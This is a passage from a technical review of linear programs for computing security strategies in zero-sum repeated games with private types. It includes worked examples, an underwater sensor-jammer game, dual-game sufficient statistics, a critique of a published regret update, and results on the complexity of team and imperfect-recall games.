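with the same equations for α. This is Theorem 2 for T = 2.

Both changes can be reversed, so every feasible solution of one program corresponds to exactly one feasible solution of the other, with the same objective value. The argument works for any number of stages. In the inequality for a history h, the payoffs from before h are multiplied by α(r,h) on the left and by the weights α(r,h,i) on the right. These weights add up to α(r,h), so the earlier payoffs cancel.

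The two programs have almost the same size. The general one has two extra variables, v₀ and x(∅), and two extra constraints, all for the empty sequences. Li and colleagues state that their programs are linear in the size of the game tree, which is also the bound in von Stengel's theorem. They also cite his 1996 paper for perfect recall, in a proof that a player loses nothing by using realisation plans. The theorem applies to any finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall.

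### A game solved both ways

A small example shows how the two sets of variables fit together. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, discuss a stage game that they credit to Aumann and Maschler. Player 1 has type A or B with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 has no private information. Player 1 wins a prize only if the players choose up and left when the type is A, or down and right when it is B. The prize is 4 here instead of the original 1, to avoid some fractions.

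Suppose the players play this game twice. Player 1 could use the type in the first stage by choosing up with A and down with B. This earns 2 on average in that stage but reveals the type to player 2, who can then hold the second-stage payoff to 0. Player 1 could also ignore the type and toss a coin both times, which earns 1 on average in each stage. Both strategies guarantee an expected total of 2.

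The linear program's solution combines them. Player 1 tosses a coin in the first stage regardless of type and uses the type in the second. Each first-stage move then has weight x = 1/2 for each type, and α = 1/4. The variables for the four possible first stages are as follows.

| First stage | v in the general program | Contribution of the first stage | u in Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
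| down, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| up, right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| down, right | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If player 2 starts with left, the general program adds the first two entries of its column and gets 2 + 1 = 3. Theorem 2's program adds the first-stage payoff to the two future payoffs and gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Starting with right also gives 3 in both programs.

Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 3, because player 2 can toss a coin in the first stage and then choose left with probability 1/4 if player 1 went up and 3/4 if player 1 went down. Against this strategy, type A earns an average of 2 + 1 = 3 by going up twice and 0 + 3 = 3 by going down and then up. The same holds for type B with the directions exchanged, so the value is 3.

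The example also shows which program would fail. Someone might write the sequence form of a repeated game with no types, where player 1 has a weight x(i) for each first move and x(i,j,i′) for each continuation, and then average the payoffs over the types. This program is linear and has a solution, but it solves a game in which player 1 never sees the type. Its value here is 2. The value of Ponssard and Sorin's one-round example fell from 3/4 to 1/2 for the same reason. Von Stengel instead defines sequences from the information sets of the tree, and in this tree the types separate the information sets. Li and colleagues would be right that von Stengel's program cannot be used if it had a single weight for each sequence of actions.

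*Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) makes their explanation harder to accept. It deals with games where only one player is informed. That player's strategy also depends on private information, and the realisation plan is indexed by it. Yet the paper presents the sequence form as usable whenever both players can record all past actions. If dependence on a type were an obstacle, it would already be one in games with a single informed player.

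### Payoffs that the players do not see

Another possible objection is that the method doesn't apply because the general program starts from the total payoffs at the ends of the tree, while the players in these games never observe their payoffs during play.

Private types do not break the standard construction, because the payoffs in the matrix A are data for whoever computes the strategy. What the players observe enters the program only through the information sets. In the game just solved, player 2 has a single information set after up and left. It contains one point where player 1 has just earned 4 and another where player 1 has earned nothing.

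Hiding the payoffs does change the game, however. Gilpin and Sandholm remark that if the players saw them, they could soon work out the types. In the example, player 2 would learn the type after up and left or after down and right. Player 2 could choose the first-stage move by tossing a coin and, if the payoff revealed the type, hold player 1 to 0 in the second stage. If it did not, player 2 would repeat the first move. This strategy holds each type to an average of 2, which player 1 can get by ignoring the type. Visible payoffs therefore lower the value from 3 to 2, and player 1 gains nothing from knowing the type.

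The standard construction covers more games than its intended replacement in two respects. The general program handles this version once two of player 2's second-stage information sets are each split in two, while Theorem 2 as written does not cover it because the theorem's public history consists only of moves. The general program also allows correlated types, with the joint probability π(r,s) in place of p(r)q(s).

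### What the explicit program adds

A more charitable reading emphasizes the word "directly". Von Stengel's theorem takes a game tree as its input, so applying it to a repeated Bayesian game means listing the information sets, working out the total payoff at every ending and multiplying it by the chance probabilities. In Theorem 2, these steps are already worked out. Its payoff coefficients are the entries of the stage game's payoff tables, which are the same after every history. If each player has ten types and three moves, the tables contain 900 numbers, while the tree has 8,100 endings for two stages and 72,900 for three.

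The conference version, *Computing security strategies in finite horizon repeated Bayesian games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017), supports this reading. Its abstract describes deriving the strategy by "refining the sequence form". That description is fair, since the change of variables confirms that the program is a specialised version of a general tool.

The explicit formulas also go beyond Ponssard and Sorin's program, which lists complete plans when play lasts longer than one round. With two stages and three moves per stage, each type has 81 plans but only 30 sequences in the sequence form. Gilpin and Sandholm described the repeated game with types on both sides and noted that it has a value if the number of stages is finite. They developed algorithms only for infinite repetition with one informed player and left two-sided information for future work.

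The variables u(s) give player 1's worst-case payoff against each type of opponent, not weighted by that type's probability. Li and colleagues later use them to start a strategy that needs less memory.

The program can be smaller than the general one when only one player is informed. The uninformed player's past moves then reveal nothing about any type, so the informed player can ignore them and still have a security strategy. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* uses such strategies to obtain smaller programs. In the two-stage example above, player 1 would need a weight for each (r,i,i′) instead of each (r,i,j,i′), reducing the number of weights from 20 to 12. This reduction relies on a property of the particular game, whereas Theorem 2 keeps all the histories.

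### An example with underwater sensors

Li and colleagues tested their program on a game between two underwater sensors and a jammer, which they extended from an existing one-round model. The sensors act together as player 1 and send data to a receiver, each on a different channel, one at 10–25 kHz and the other at 25–40 kHz. The jammer can put noise on one channel at a time and wants as little data as possible to get through.

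Each sensor is either 1 km or 5 km from the receiver, so the sensors have three possible types: both near (probability 0.5), one near and one far (0.3), and both far (0.2). The jammer is 0.5 km or 2 km from the receiver with equal probability. Neither side knows the other's position. The payoff at each stage is the total capacity of the two channels in bits per second.

| Sensors | Jammer at 0.5 km, jams channel 1 | Jammer at 0.5 km, jams channel 2 | Jammer at 2 km, jams channel 1 | Jammer at 2 km, jams channel 2 |
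|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near | 108.89 | 113.78 | 122.30 | 154.40 |
| One near, on channel 1 | 11.48 | 107.38 | 24.89 | 107.42 |
| One near, on channel 2 | 99.04 | 20.15 | 100.26 | 60.77 |
| Both far | 1.64 | 13.75 | 2.85 | 13.79 |

When the sensors are at different distances, most of the data comes from the nearer one, so they try to keep it off the jammed channel. When the distances are equal, swapping channels doesn't change the capacity, so their choice matters only for what the jammer might infer from it.

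For two stages, Theorem 2 gives a program with 40 variables and 35 constraints, excluding the non-negativity constraints on the weights. A table of complete plans would have 512 rows and 64 columns even after merging. Li and colleagues solved both the sensors' and the jammer's programs, and each gave a total value of 162.49 bit/s over the two stages.

The value breaks down by type. The sensors' strategy guarantees 145.45 against the closer jammer and 179.53 against the more distant one, for an average of 162.49. The jammer's strategy limits the sensors to 234.77 if both are near, 141.44 if only one is, and 13.38 if both are far. Weighted by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these limits also average 162.49, so both strategies are optimal, up to rounding.

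In the first stage, the more distant jammer always jams channel 1, while the closer one jams channel 2 with probability 0.932. This reveals much about the jammer's position, but it also balances the two channels, so either arrangement of the near and far sensors yields about 62.9 bit/s in that stage. If channel 1 was jammed, the jammer is probably the distant one and will probably jam channel 1 again, so the sensors always put the near sensor on channel 2. If channel 2 was jammed, the sensors know that the jammer is close, and the jammer chooses its second-stage channel by a coin toss to stay unpredictable.

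Li and colleagues write that the jammer can observe whether a near or a far sensor is using a channel. Taken literally, this would reveal the sensors' type after the first stage, much as visible payoffs would. But in their program, the jammer learns only which of the two actions the sensors chose. A jammer who also learned the distances could do at least as well, so the value of that game would be 162.49 or lower.

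They then simulated the two-stage game in 30 experiments of 100 games each, with both sides using the computed strategies. Total capacity ranged from 142.12 to 185.23 bit/s. These figures are evidently averages for each experiment, since a single game with two far sensors yields less than 28 bit/s. The overall mean was 162.79 bit/s, which differs from the computed value by 0.30. That difference is well within chance, because the standard error of the mean over 3,000 games is a little under 2 bit/s. The simulation checks that the strategies were calculated and carried out correctly, but it doesn't test them against an opponent who plays differently. The guarantee for that case comes from the linear programs.

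## What can replace the full history when the game is repeated?

The program for T stages includes an information set for each type of player 1 after each public history. In the jamming game, where player 1 has three types and each player has two moves, player 1 has 3 information sets at the first stage, 12 at the second and 48 at the third, for a total of 4ᵀ − 1 over T stages.

| Stages | Player 1's information sets | Variables in the program |
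|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 63 | 168 |
| 5 | 1,023 | 2,728 |
| 10 | 1,048,575 | 2,796,200 |

With twenty stages, the game has about a trillion information sets. Besides solving the program, the player has to store the strategy and look up the right entry during play. Many histories differ only in ways that no longer matter, so a sufficient statistic, a summary of fixed size, can replace them.

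### When only one player has a type

The informed player (player 1) can ignore the past moves of the uninformed player (player 2), and so can player 2. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* adds that if one player ignores these moves, the other loses nothing by doing the same. The proof replaces a strategy that reacts to player 2's past moves with a suitable average over those moves. With three types and two moves per stage, player 1 then has only 3(2ᵀ − 1) information sets in a game of T stages, or 3,069 for ten stages.

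However, if player 2 ignores their own past moves, they have in effect forgotten them. In the reduced tree, one of player 2's information sets contains both points that follow left and points that follow right. This violates perfect recall, so the standard proof no longer applies. Player 1 remembers their own moves and can still use realisation weights.

The problem nevertheless stays linear, because the total payoff is a sum over stages and nothing at a later stage depends on what player 2 did earlier. The expected payoff therefore never multiplies two of player 2's move probabilities together. Let h be a list of player 1's own moves, and let x(r,h) be the product of their probabilities for type r. Player 1's program is

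```
maximise    sum over h of v(h)
subject to  v(h) ≤ sum over r and i of p(r)·g(r,i,j)·x(r,hi)    for every h and j
            sum over i of x(r,hi) = x(r,h)                      for every r and h
            x(r,∅) = 1,  x ≥ 0
```

where h runs over all lists of fewer than T moves. The variable v(h) is the contribution of the stage that follows h. Player 2's reply at one stage places no restriction on the replies at other stages, so player 1 can take the worst case of each stage separately.

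Player 2 chooses a probability y(j|h) for each move after each list h. The program compares every complete list of player 1's moves with a limit w(r) on what type r can earn:

```
minimise    sum over r of p(r)·w(r)
subject to  w(r) ≥ sum over t and j of g(r,iₜ,j)·y(j|i₁…iₜ₋₁)    for every r and list i₁…i_T
            sum over j of y(j|h) = 1                             for every h
            y ≥ 0
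```

Both programs grow in proportion to the number of moves player 2 has at each stage, but exponentially with the number of stages.

The same paper applies these programs to a network that sends data over one of two channels in each of three stages. One channel has capacity 3 and the other capacity 1. Only the network knows which is which, and each arrangement has probability 1/2. An intruder sees which channel the network uses but not how much data gets through. At each stage, the intruder either blocks a channel, which adds 1 to the network's payoff, or just watches. The network's program has 35 variables, whereas a program with full histories would have 215.

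The value of this game is 6.57. If the network ignores what it knows, it can secure 2 per stage, or 6 in total. If it uses the better channel immediately, it secures 2.5 in the first stage, but the intruder then knows which channel is better and can hold it to 5/3 in each of the other two stages, for a total of 5.83. If it hides the information for two stages and uses it in the third, it guarantees 6.5. The security strategy does slightly better by revealing a little of the information early, using the better channel with probability 0.64 in the first stage. In 5,000 simulated games between the two computed strategies, the average payoff was 6.58.

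### Why a belief is not enough for the uninformed player

The informed player, player 1, can summarise the past by a belief, which is the probability that an observer who knows player 1's strategy would assign to each of player 1's types. Player 1 knows the strategy too, and so can update the belief by Bayes' rule after each move. To play a security strategy, player 1 then needs only the actual type, this belief and the number of stages left.

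Player 2 can't calculate the belief without knowing player 1's strategy, and a security strategy must not depend on guessing that strategy. Even the correct belief would not be enough, for example in a three-stage version of the earlier game. The two types are equally likely. Type A wins 4 if the players choose up and left, type B wins 4 if they choose down and right, and all other payoffs are 0.

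Player 1 can guarantee 4 by tossing a coin in the first two stages and using the type in the third, which earns 1 + 1 + 2. Player 2 can hold both types to 4 by tossing a coin in the first two stages. In the third, player 2 chooses right if player 1 went up twice, left if player 1 went down twice, and tosses a coin otherwise.

Under player 1's strategy, the belief after the first stage is still 1/2 for each type, whether player 1 went up or down. But player 2 must continue differently after each move. After up, type A may already have earned 2 on average, so player 2 must limit A to 2 in the remaining stages and can allow B 4. After down, these limits are reversed. If player 2 considered only the belief and played the security strategy for two stages, which limits both types to 3, type A could earn 2 + 3 = 5 by starting with up, and type B could earn 5 by starting with down.

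*Player type distributions as state variables and information relevation* (1992) states in its abstract that beliefs can replace histories in a discounted game if the value is a differentiable function of those beliefs. In the prize game, the two-stage value has a kink at a belief of 1/2, so it isn't differentiable there. At that belief, limits of 2 and 4, 3 and 3, or 4 and 2 all average 3, so the belief doesn't determine which pair player 2 should use. Player 2 therefore has to remember the limits themselves.

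### Dual games

Bernard De Meyer provided the framework for this in 1996 with dual games, and Dinah Rosenberg studied them in 1998 for games where both players have types. A dual game is a modified version of the original game, not the dual of a linear program. In the version that helps player 1, player 2 chooses their type s instead of receiving it from chance. Player 1 doesn't see which type player 2 chose, and collects a payment ν(s) on top of the stage payoffs. Chance still draws player 1's type from p.

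Let V(p,q) be the value of the original game and W(p,ν) that of the dual game. They are related by

```
W(p,ν) = min over q of [ V(p,q) + sum over s of q(s)·ν(s) ]
V(p,q) = max over ν of [ W(p,ν) − sum over s of q(s)·ν(s) ]
```

The first formula holds because when player 2 chooses types with probabilities q, the result is the original game with prior q, plus the extra payments. The second holds because V is convex in q, and a convex function is the maximum of the linear functions that lie below it.

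De Meyer and Rosenberg's results show that if ν attains the maximum in the second formula, a security strategy for the dual game is also a security strategy for the original game. Li and colleagues found that this vector is ν(s) = −u(s), where u(s) is the payoff that player 1's security strategy guarantees against type s. The program for T stages already computes these payoffs.

This works because player 1 can use the original security strategy in the dual game and get at least u(s) − u(s) = 0, whichever type player 2 chooses. No strategy can guarantee more, because a strategy that did would earn more than u(s) against every type and so guarantee more than the value of the original game. Conversely, a strategy that guarantees 0 in the dual game earns at least u(s) against each type. Its average payoff over the prior is then at least V(p,q), so it is also a security strategy in the original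 game.

Li and colleagues call ν the initial regret. It is the payoff so far, which is zero before play begins, minus the payoff that player 1 is counting on.

### Belief, regret and stage

The same idea works in the middle of a game with types on both sides. Suppose the players have just made moves i and j. Let λ(i) be the total probability with which player 1's strategy chooses i, averaged over player 1's types. An observer's belief about player 1's type changes from p to

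p⁺(r) = p(r)σ(i|r)/λ(i).

The linear program's solution also contains u(s,ij), the future payoff it counts on against type s, multiplied by λ(i). The new regret can therefore be

ν⁺(s) = −u(s,ij)/λ(i).

Player 1 can now replace the rest of the original plan with any strategy that guarantees at least 0 in the dual game with belief p⁺ and regret ν⁺. At least one such strategy exists, because the rest of the original plan is one. Any such strategy earns at least the promised amount against every type, so the inequalities that established the original guarantee still hold. Player 1 therefore needs to remember only p⁺ and ν⁺ from the past.

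The sufficient statistic therefore consists of the belief about player 1's own type, one regret for each type of player 2, and the stage. Player 1 can calculate all of it without knowing player 2's strategy. To find the next move, player 1 solves the dual game for the remaining stages:

```
maximise    z
subject to  z ≤ ν(s) + u(s,∅)    for every type s
            the constraints of the program for the remaining stages,
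            with the current belief in place of p
```

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Solve the program for T stages, set ν(s) = −u(s,∅), and start with the prior as the belief.
2. Solve the dual game's program for the remaining stages.
3. Choose a move for the actual type r with the probabilities α(r,i)/p(r), where p is the current belief.
4. After both players announce their moves, update the belief and the regrets, and return to step 2 until the game ends.

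Player 2 follows the same procedure with the roles exchanged. In the jamming game, the sensors need to store only three probabilities, two regrets and the stage. This reduces memory but not computation, because the first step solves the full program, whose solution already contains a complete strategy.

In the two-stage jamming game, the published initial regrets are the negatives of the guarantees against each type, so each side's prior-weighted average regret is −162.49. Li and colleagues repeated their simulation with strategies based on these statistics. The averages of the 30 experiments ranged from 144.38 to 180.31 bit/s, with an overall mean of 162.32.

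### A problem with the published update

Li and colleagues update the regrets by a different rule. They add the expected payoff of the stage just played:

ν⁺(s) = ν(s) + sum over r of p⁺(r)·g(r,s,i,j).

The regret is then the expected payoff so far minus the total the player was counting on. This is easy to interpret, but a player who follows the rule may not get the full guarantee.

The three-stage prize game shows how. Player 2 has only one type there, so the rule adds the payoff that each type of player 1 would have received from the actual moves. Player 2 starts with a regret of −4 for each type and tosses a coin. If the first moves are up and left, the regrets become 0 for A and −4 for B. The dual game then tells player 2 to limit A to 4/3 and B to 16/3 over the last two stages. If the first moves are up and right, both regrets stay at −4, and player 2 limits both types to 3. By starting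 with up, type A can therefore average

1/2 × (4 + 4/3) + 1/2 × (0 + 3) = 4 1/6.

Type B can get the same by starting with down, so player 2 no longer holds player 1 to the value of 4.

The rule makes player 2 overreact to the coin. Before the toss, going up was worth 2 to type A on average, so the regrets after up should be −2 and −4 whichever way the coin fell. Player 2 could then limit A to 2 and B to 4. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* averages over the uninformed player's own move in this way, and its rule gives the correct result.

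When both players have private types, a player can't simply average over their own moves, since each move leads to a different belief about that player's type. Taking the regrets from the program's solution avoids this problem. In the proof of their Lemma 17, Li and colleagues move a minimum over player 2's types inside an average over player 1's moves, which would be valid only if player 2 could choose a new type after seeing each move.

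The strategy that Li and colleagues print for the sensors also guarantees less than they report. Suppose one sensor is near and one is far, the near one used channel 2 in the first stage, and the jammer jammed channel 1. The printed strategy then moves the near sensor to channel 1 with probability 0.068, whereas the original security strategy never does. If the more distant jammer jams channel 1 in both stages, the sensors average 178.27 instead of the 179.53 that the original strategy guarantees. The printed strategy therefore guarantees about 161.8 overall, although Li and colleagues report checking it and getting 162.49. The simulations could not have revealed such a small difference, because their standard error is almost 2 bit/s and the simulated jammer was not looking for weaknesses.

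### Discounted games without a last stage

If a game has no last stage, no table of histories can hold a complete strategy, so a summary of fixed size is essential. In a discounted game, the payoff at stage t has weight δ(1 − δ)ᵗ⁻¹ for some δ between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and a larger δ puts more weight on the early stages.

Li and colleagues note that computing the exact value and the initial regrets is a non-convex problem, so they approximate both. They first solve a game that stops after T stages and take the initial regrets from it. At every stage of the real game, the player then solves a dual game of T + 1 stages, plays only its first move, updates the statistics, and looks T + 1 stages ahead again. Their update of the regrets becomes

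ν⁺(s) = [ν(s) + δ × (sum over r of p⁺(r)·g(r,s,i,j))]/(1 − δ).

Dividing by 1 − δ restores the weights to their original scale, so the next stage can be treated as the first. The belief and the regrets are then enough, without the stage number.

Let E be the largest error, over all priors, in the value of the T-stage game. Each additional stage multiplies the bound on E by 1 − δ. According to the paper's Theorem 18, the approximate strategy guarantees a payoff within

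2(1 − δ)E/δ

of the true value. An error of at most 2(1 − δ)E can enter at each stage, and discounting limits the sum of these errors to 1/δ times that amount. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* proves the same bound for games with one informed player. With types on both sides, the published proof relies on the faulty update, so it doesn't establish the bound.

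For the jamming game, Li and colleagues set δ = 0.7 and T = 3. The three-stage game has a value of 78.28 bit/s. Subtracting 2.83 for the approximate strategy gives a predicted minimum of 75.44, after rounding. Adding the same 2.83 and up to 4.17 for the stages that the truncated game leaves out gives a predicted maximum of 85.28. They ran 100 games of ten stages and observed a mean of 82.15.

This result is within the predicted range but is weak evidence for the method. Most of the variation between games comes from the sensors' distances, and the standard error of a mean over 100 games is nearly 5 bit/s, about half the width of the range. Both sides also used the approximate strategies, so the experiment did not test either strategy against its worst-case opponent.

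Discounting can change how the informed player should use a secret. In the network game with δ = 0.7, using the better channel from the start guarantees 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 2.25, which is close to the game's value. Hiding the better channel has little benefit because the first stage has so much weight in the total payoff. In the three-stage game without discounting, using the better channel immediately was worse than ignoring the information.

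The player's memory no longer grows with the length of the game, but the size of the program at each step still grows exponentially with the number of stages it looks ahead. In the jamming game, each additional stage roughly quadruples the program's size. Four stages carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight when δ = 0.7, but it takes 90 stages to reach 99 per cent when δ = 0.05, and a program that looks 90 stages ahead would be far too large to solve.

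### Types that change during the game

A type may also change during the game, as when a sensor network switches to other sensors or an attacker moves. In *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Li, Langbort and Shamma study a case where only player 1 sees the current type and only player 1's moves influence the next one. Player 1 still has a security strategy that depends on the stage, the current type and an observer's belief about it. After each move, the observer updates this belief by Bayes' rule and then applies the probabilities of moving from one type to another. Player 2 can use the regrets and the stage. Both players can still ignore player 2's past moves, so the programs' size remains linear in the number of moves player 2 has at each stage.

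When both players have changing types, the histories multiply faster. If player 1 has three types and each player has two moves, each stage multiplies player 1's information sets by 12 instead of 4, because a new type follows each pair of moves. Over ten stages, player 1 has about 17 billion information sets.

*LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies* (Orpa and Li, 2020) treats this case with beliefs and a vector that plays the role of the regrets. A linear program chooses a new vector for every possible pair of moves, taking the changes of type into account, instead of updating the vector by adding up payoffs. Because it chooses these vectors together, it can balance the player's needs after one move against those after another, which the additive rule cannot do.

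For long games, they divide the stages into windows. The player solves a program for the first n stages and plays the resulting strategy, while updating the belief and the vector after each stage. At the start of the next window, the player solves a dual game of n stages from the current statistics. If each stage counts d times as much as the one before, the game has N stages, and no payoff is negative or larger than G, the loss compared with the value is at most

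dⁿ(1 − dᴺ⁻ⁿ)G/(1 − d).

This bound reveals little about the method. Its proof uses only the fact that play is optimal in the first window, so the bound would also hold for a player who moved at random afterwards. It is also very loose when later stages matter. For 36 stages, windows of three and d = 0.9 in their version of the jamming game, the permitted loss is about 1,091, while the highest average total payoff in their simulations was 751.

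Orpa and Li could compute the exact value only for games of up to four stages. In a four-stage game with d = 0.3, the value was 112.90. In simulations of this game, sensors that planned in windows of two stages averaged 105.49 against a jammer using its security strategy. When the jammer planned in windows and the sensors used their security strategy, the sensors averaged 116.27. Both averages differed from the value by less than the bound of 18.07.

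They compared windows of two and three stages in 36-stage games, with the other side following a fixed rule. The table gives the sensors' average payoff over 500 games for some of the discount factors.

| d | Sensors plan 2 stages | Sensors plan 3 stages | Jammer plans 2 stages | Jammer plans 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.38 | 91.47 | 89.95 | 85.65 |
| 0.3 | 120.44 | 124.08 | 114.04 | 113.84 |
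| 0.5 | 160.78 | 178.09 | 148.99 | 153.62 |
| 0.7 | 250.33 | 274.19 | 244.05 | 244.29 |
| 0.9 | 677.79 | 750.85 | 689.66 | 708.04 |

The sensors did better with longer windows at every discount factor. The jammer, which wants a low payoff, did worse with longer windows at all five factors from 0.5 to 0.9, although Orpa and Li conclude that it did better. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The strategies are also designed to do well against the most damaging opponent, so looking further ahead need not improve the result against an opponent who follows a fixed rule.

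## Which kinds of private information lie beyond the linear program?

A linear program finds the security strategy even when types change during play, provided that the tree is finite, the players remember what they see, the prior is known, and the payoffs are exactly opposed. Dropping any of these assumptions invalidates a particular step of the derivation. In some cases another linear program can still solve the problem, and in others the problem becomes much harder.

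### Teammates with different types

Bridge partners win or lose together, but they hold different cards and may not tell each other what they have. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) treats such a partnership as a single player with imperfect recall. This player sees North's cards when North bids but has forgotten them by the time South bids.

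*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Chance draws 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows the bit to a sender. The sender announces 0 or 1 and may lie. A receiver on the sender's team and an opposing eavesdropper both hear the announcement, and each guesses the bit. The team wins 1 if the receiver is right and the eavesdropper is wrong, and otherwise loses 1.

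If the teammates randomise independently, they cannot guarantee more than −1/2, because the eavesdropper can copy the receiver's strategy. For any given bit and announcement, the receiver and the eavesdropper each guess right with the same probability r, independently of each other. The team wins with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4, so its average payoff is at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

The teammates do better if they toss a coin together before the game and keep the result secret. On heads, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. On tails, the sender lies and the receiver guesses the opposite. The receiver is always right, while the eavesdropper learns nothing and is wrong half the time, so the team averages 0.

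The sequence form fails for this team at the receiver's information set. After the announcement "0", the set contains a point where the bit was 0 and the sender told the truth, and another where the bit was 1 and the sender lied. Two different sequences of the team lead there, so there is no single σₕ whose weight the receiver's guesses could divide. Writing a separate equation for each sequence would let the receiver guess differently at two points that look the same. If the teammates randomise independently, ruling this out requires

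x(0, "0", guess 0) / x(0, "0") = x(1, "0", guess 0) / x(1, "0"),

where the first entry is the bit and the second the announcement. Clearing the fractions gives products of variables, and the problem is no longer linear.

### Irrational probabilities and missing equilibria

Koller and Megiddo (1992) found that a forgetful player's best behaviour strategy may need irrational probabilities. In a game from Gimbert and colleagues, the value is irrational too. A player chooses 0 or 1, forgets the choice and chooses again. The opponent then chooses 0 or 1 without having seen either choice. The player receives 2 if all three choices are 0, 1 if all three are 1, and nothing otherwise. Choosing 0 with probability x the first time and y the second time guarantees

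min(2xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)).

The maximum is 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343, at x = y = √2 − 1. A linear program with rational coefficients can only have a rational optimal value, so none can have this one. With a single coin toss for both choices, the player could choose 0 twice with probability 1/3 and 1 twice with probability 2/3, which guarantees 2/3.

Irrational probabilities can arise even without an opponent. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen's *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* gives an example in which a player goes left or right three times without knowing which of the three choices they are making. The player loses 2 for three lefts, 1 for three rights, and nothing for any other combination. The best probability of going left is again √2 − 1.

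Without perfect recall, the best values that the two players can guarantee may also differ. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a penalty shoot-out where the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it and picks again before kicking. The shooter scores only if both picks match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. The shooter gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise. With behaviour strategies, the shooter can guarantee only 0, but the goalkeeper cannot hold the shooter below 1. The game therefore has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

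### How hard team games are

The max-min problem under imperfect recall is NP-hard by a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, which Hansen and colleagues also use. Take a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The opponent picks a clause, and the forgetful player sets its three variables to true or false one at a time, knowing only which variable is current. The player wins if the clause is true. The player can guarantee a win exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause at once, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. In the team version of the game, each variable belongs to a different teammate.

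In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove NP-hardness even for one player with three moves per information set, in a tree of depth three where no path visits the same information set twice. One of their practical examples is a driving assistant that must judge how good a driver is but may not store data about that person.

Carminati and colleagues separate the cases by how the teammates randomise and whom they face:

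| Randomisation | Team against one player | Team against team |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, before play | NP-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Independent | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A machine that gets instant answers to NP questions could solve a Δ₂ᵖ problem in polynomial time. A Σ₂ᵖ problem, which is probably harder, involves deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. The results for independent randomisation allow a small error in the value. Gimbert and colleagues show that without this allowance, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, which nobody had shown to be in NP when they wrote.

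The difficulty also depends on what a player forgets. If players forget only their own earlier moves and what followed from them, a shared coin is enough, because the complete plan drawn before play already fixes those moves. The method of Carminati and colleagues then runs in polynomial time. The hard cases are those where the combined player forgets something learned from outside, such as a teammate's card.

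### A sequence form for teams

*Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) proposes a replacement for the sequence form that works when teammates can randomise together beforehand. The method uses an imaginary coordinator who hears only what the whole team knows. In the game with the eavesdropper, the coordinator cannot see the bit, so the coordinator gives the sender an instruction that covers both values of the bit: tell the truth, lie, always say 0 or always say 1. After the announcement, the coordinator works out which positions are still possible and tells the receiver what to guess.

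The coordinator never forgets anything, so the usual theory applies. The teammates don't need an actual coordinator at the table, because they can draw all the instructions in advance and each follow their own part. In the example, the best plan gives "tell the truth" and "lie" a weight of 1/2 each.

Different instructions can lead to the same set of possible positions. Play continues in the same way from there, so the representation merges these branches and the tree becomes a directed acyclic graph (DAG). At each set of possible positions s, the weights satisfy

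```
sum of x(a) over the instructions a that lead to s
    =  sum of x(s,b) over the instructions b available at s
```

In the sequence form, the left-hand side has only one term. If a team has perfect recall, removing redundant nodes from the graph gives back the sequence form.

The difficulty is that a player with t possible hands and b moves for each has bᵗ possible instructions. Carminati and colleagues bound the number of edges in the graph by N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where N is the number of points in the game tree and k measures how much the combined player can forget. For two partners in Texas hold'em, who each have 1,326 possible pairs of cards, k can be as large as 2,652.

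They compared an iterative method on this graph with one that adds complete plans one at a time, much like the loop that solved the worked example with four branches. Finding the next plan is now a hard problem that takes an integer program. In the following games, two players form a team against a third. Leduc is a small poker game with two betting rounds. The times are for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

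| Game | Points in tree | k | Edges in team's graph | Build graph, then solve | Add plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 15.6 million | 66 s + 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | none | 1.4 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 3.5 million | 16 s + 5 s | 28 min |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4.2 million | 18 s + 25 s | over 6 h |

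The graph works well for long games with few possible hands but badly for short games with many, so the size of the tree alone is a poor guide to how well the graph will work.

### Players who may not randomise

Private types also cause trouble when a player has perfect recall but must follow a deterministic plan. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) motivates such plans by noting, for example, that they are easier to verify in safety-critical systems and that a security policy that rarely changes looks deterministic to an attacker anyway.

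Suppose player 1 draws type r with probability p(r), both players pick left or right at the same time, and player 1 wins 1 if they pick the same side. Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin. A deterministic plan assigns each type to a side, and player 2 can then pick the side with the smaller total probability. To guarantee 1/2 with a deterministic plan, player 1 must divide the types into two groups with exactly equal probability. Deciding whether such a division exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

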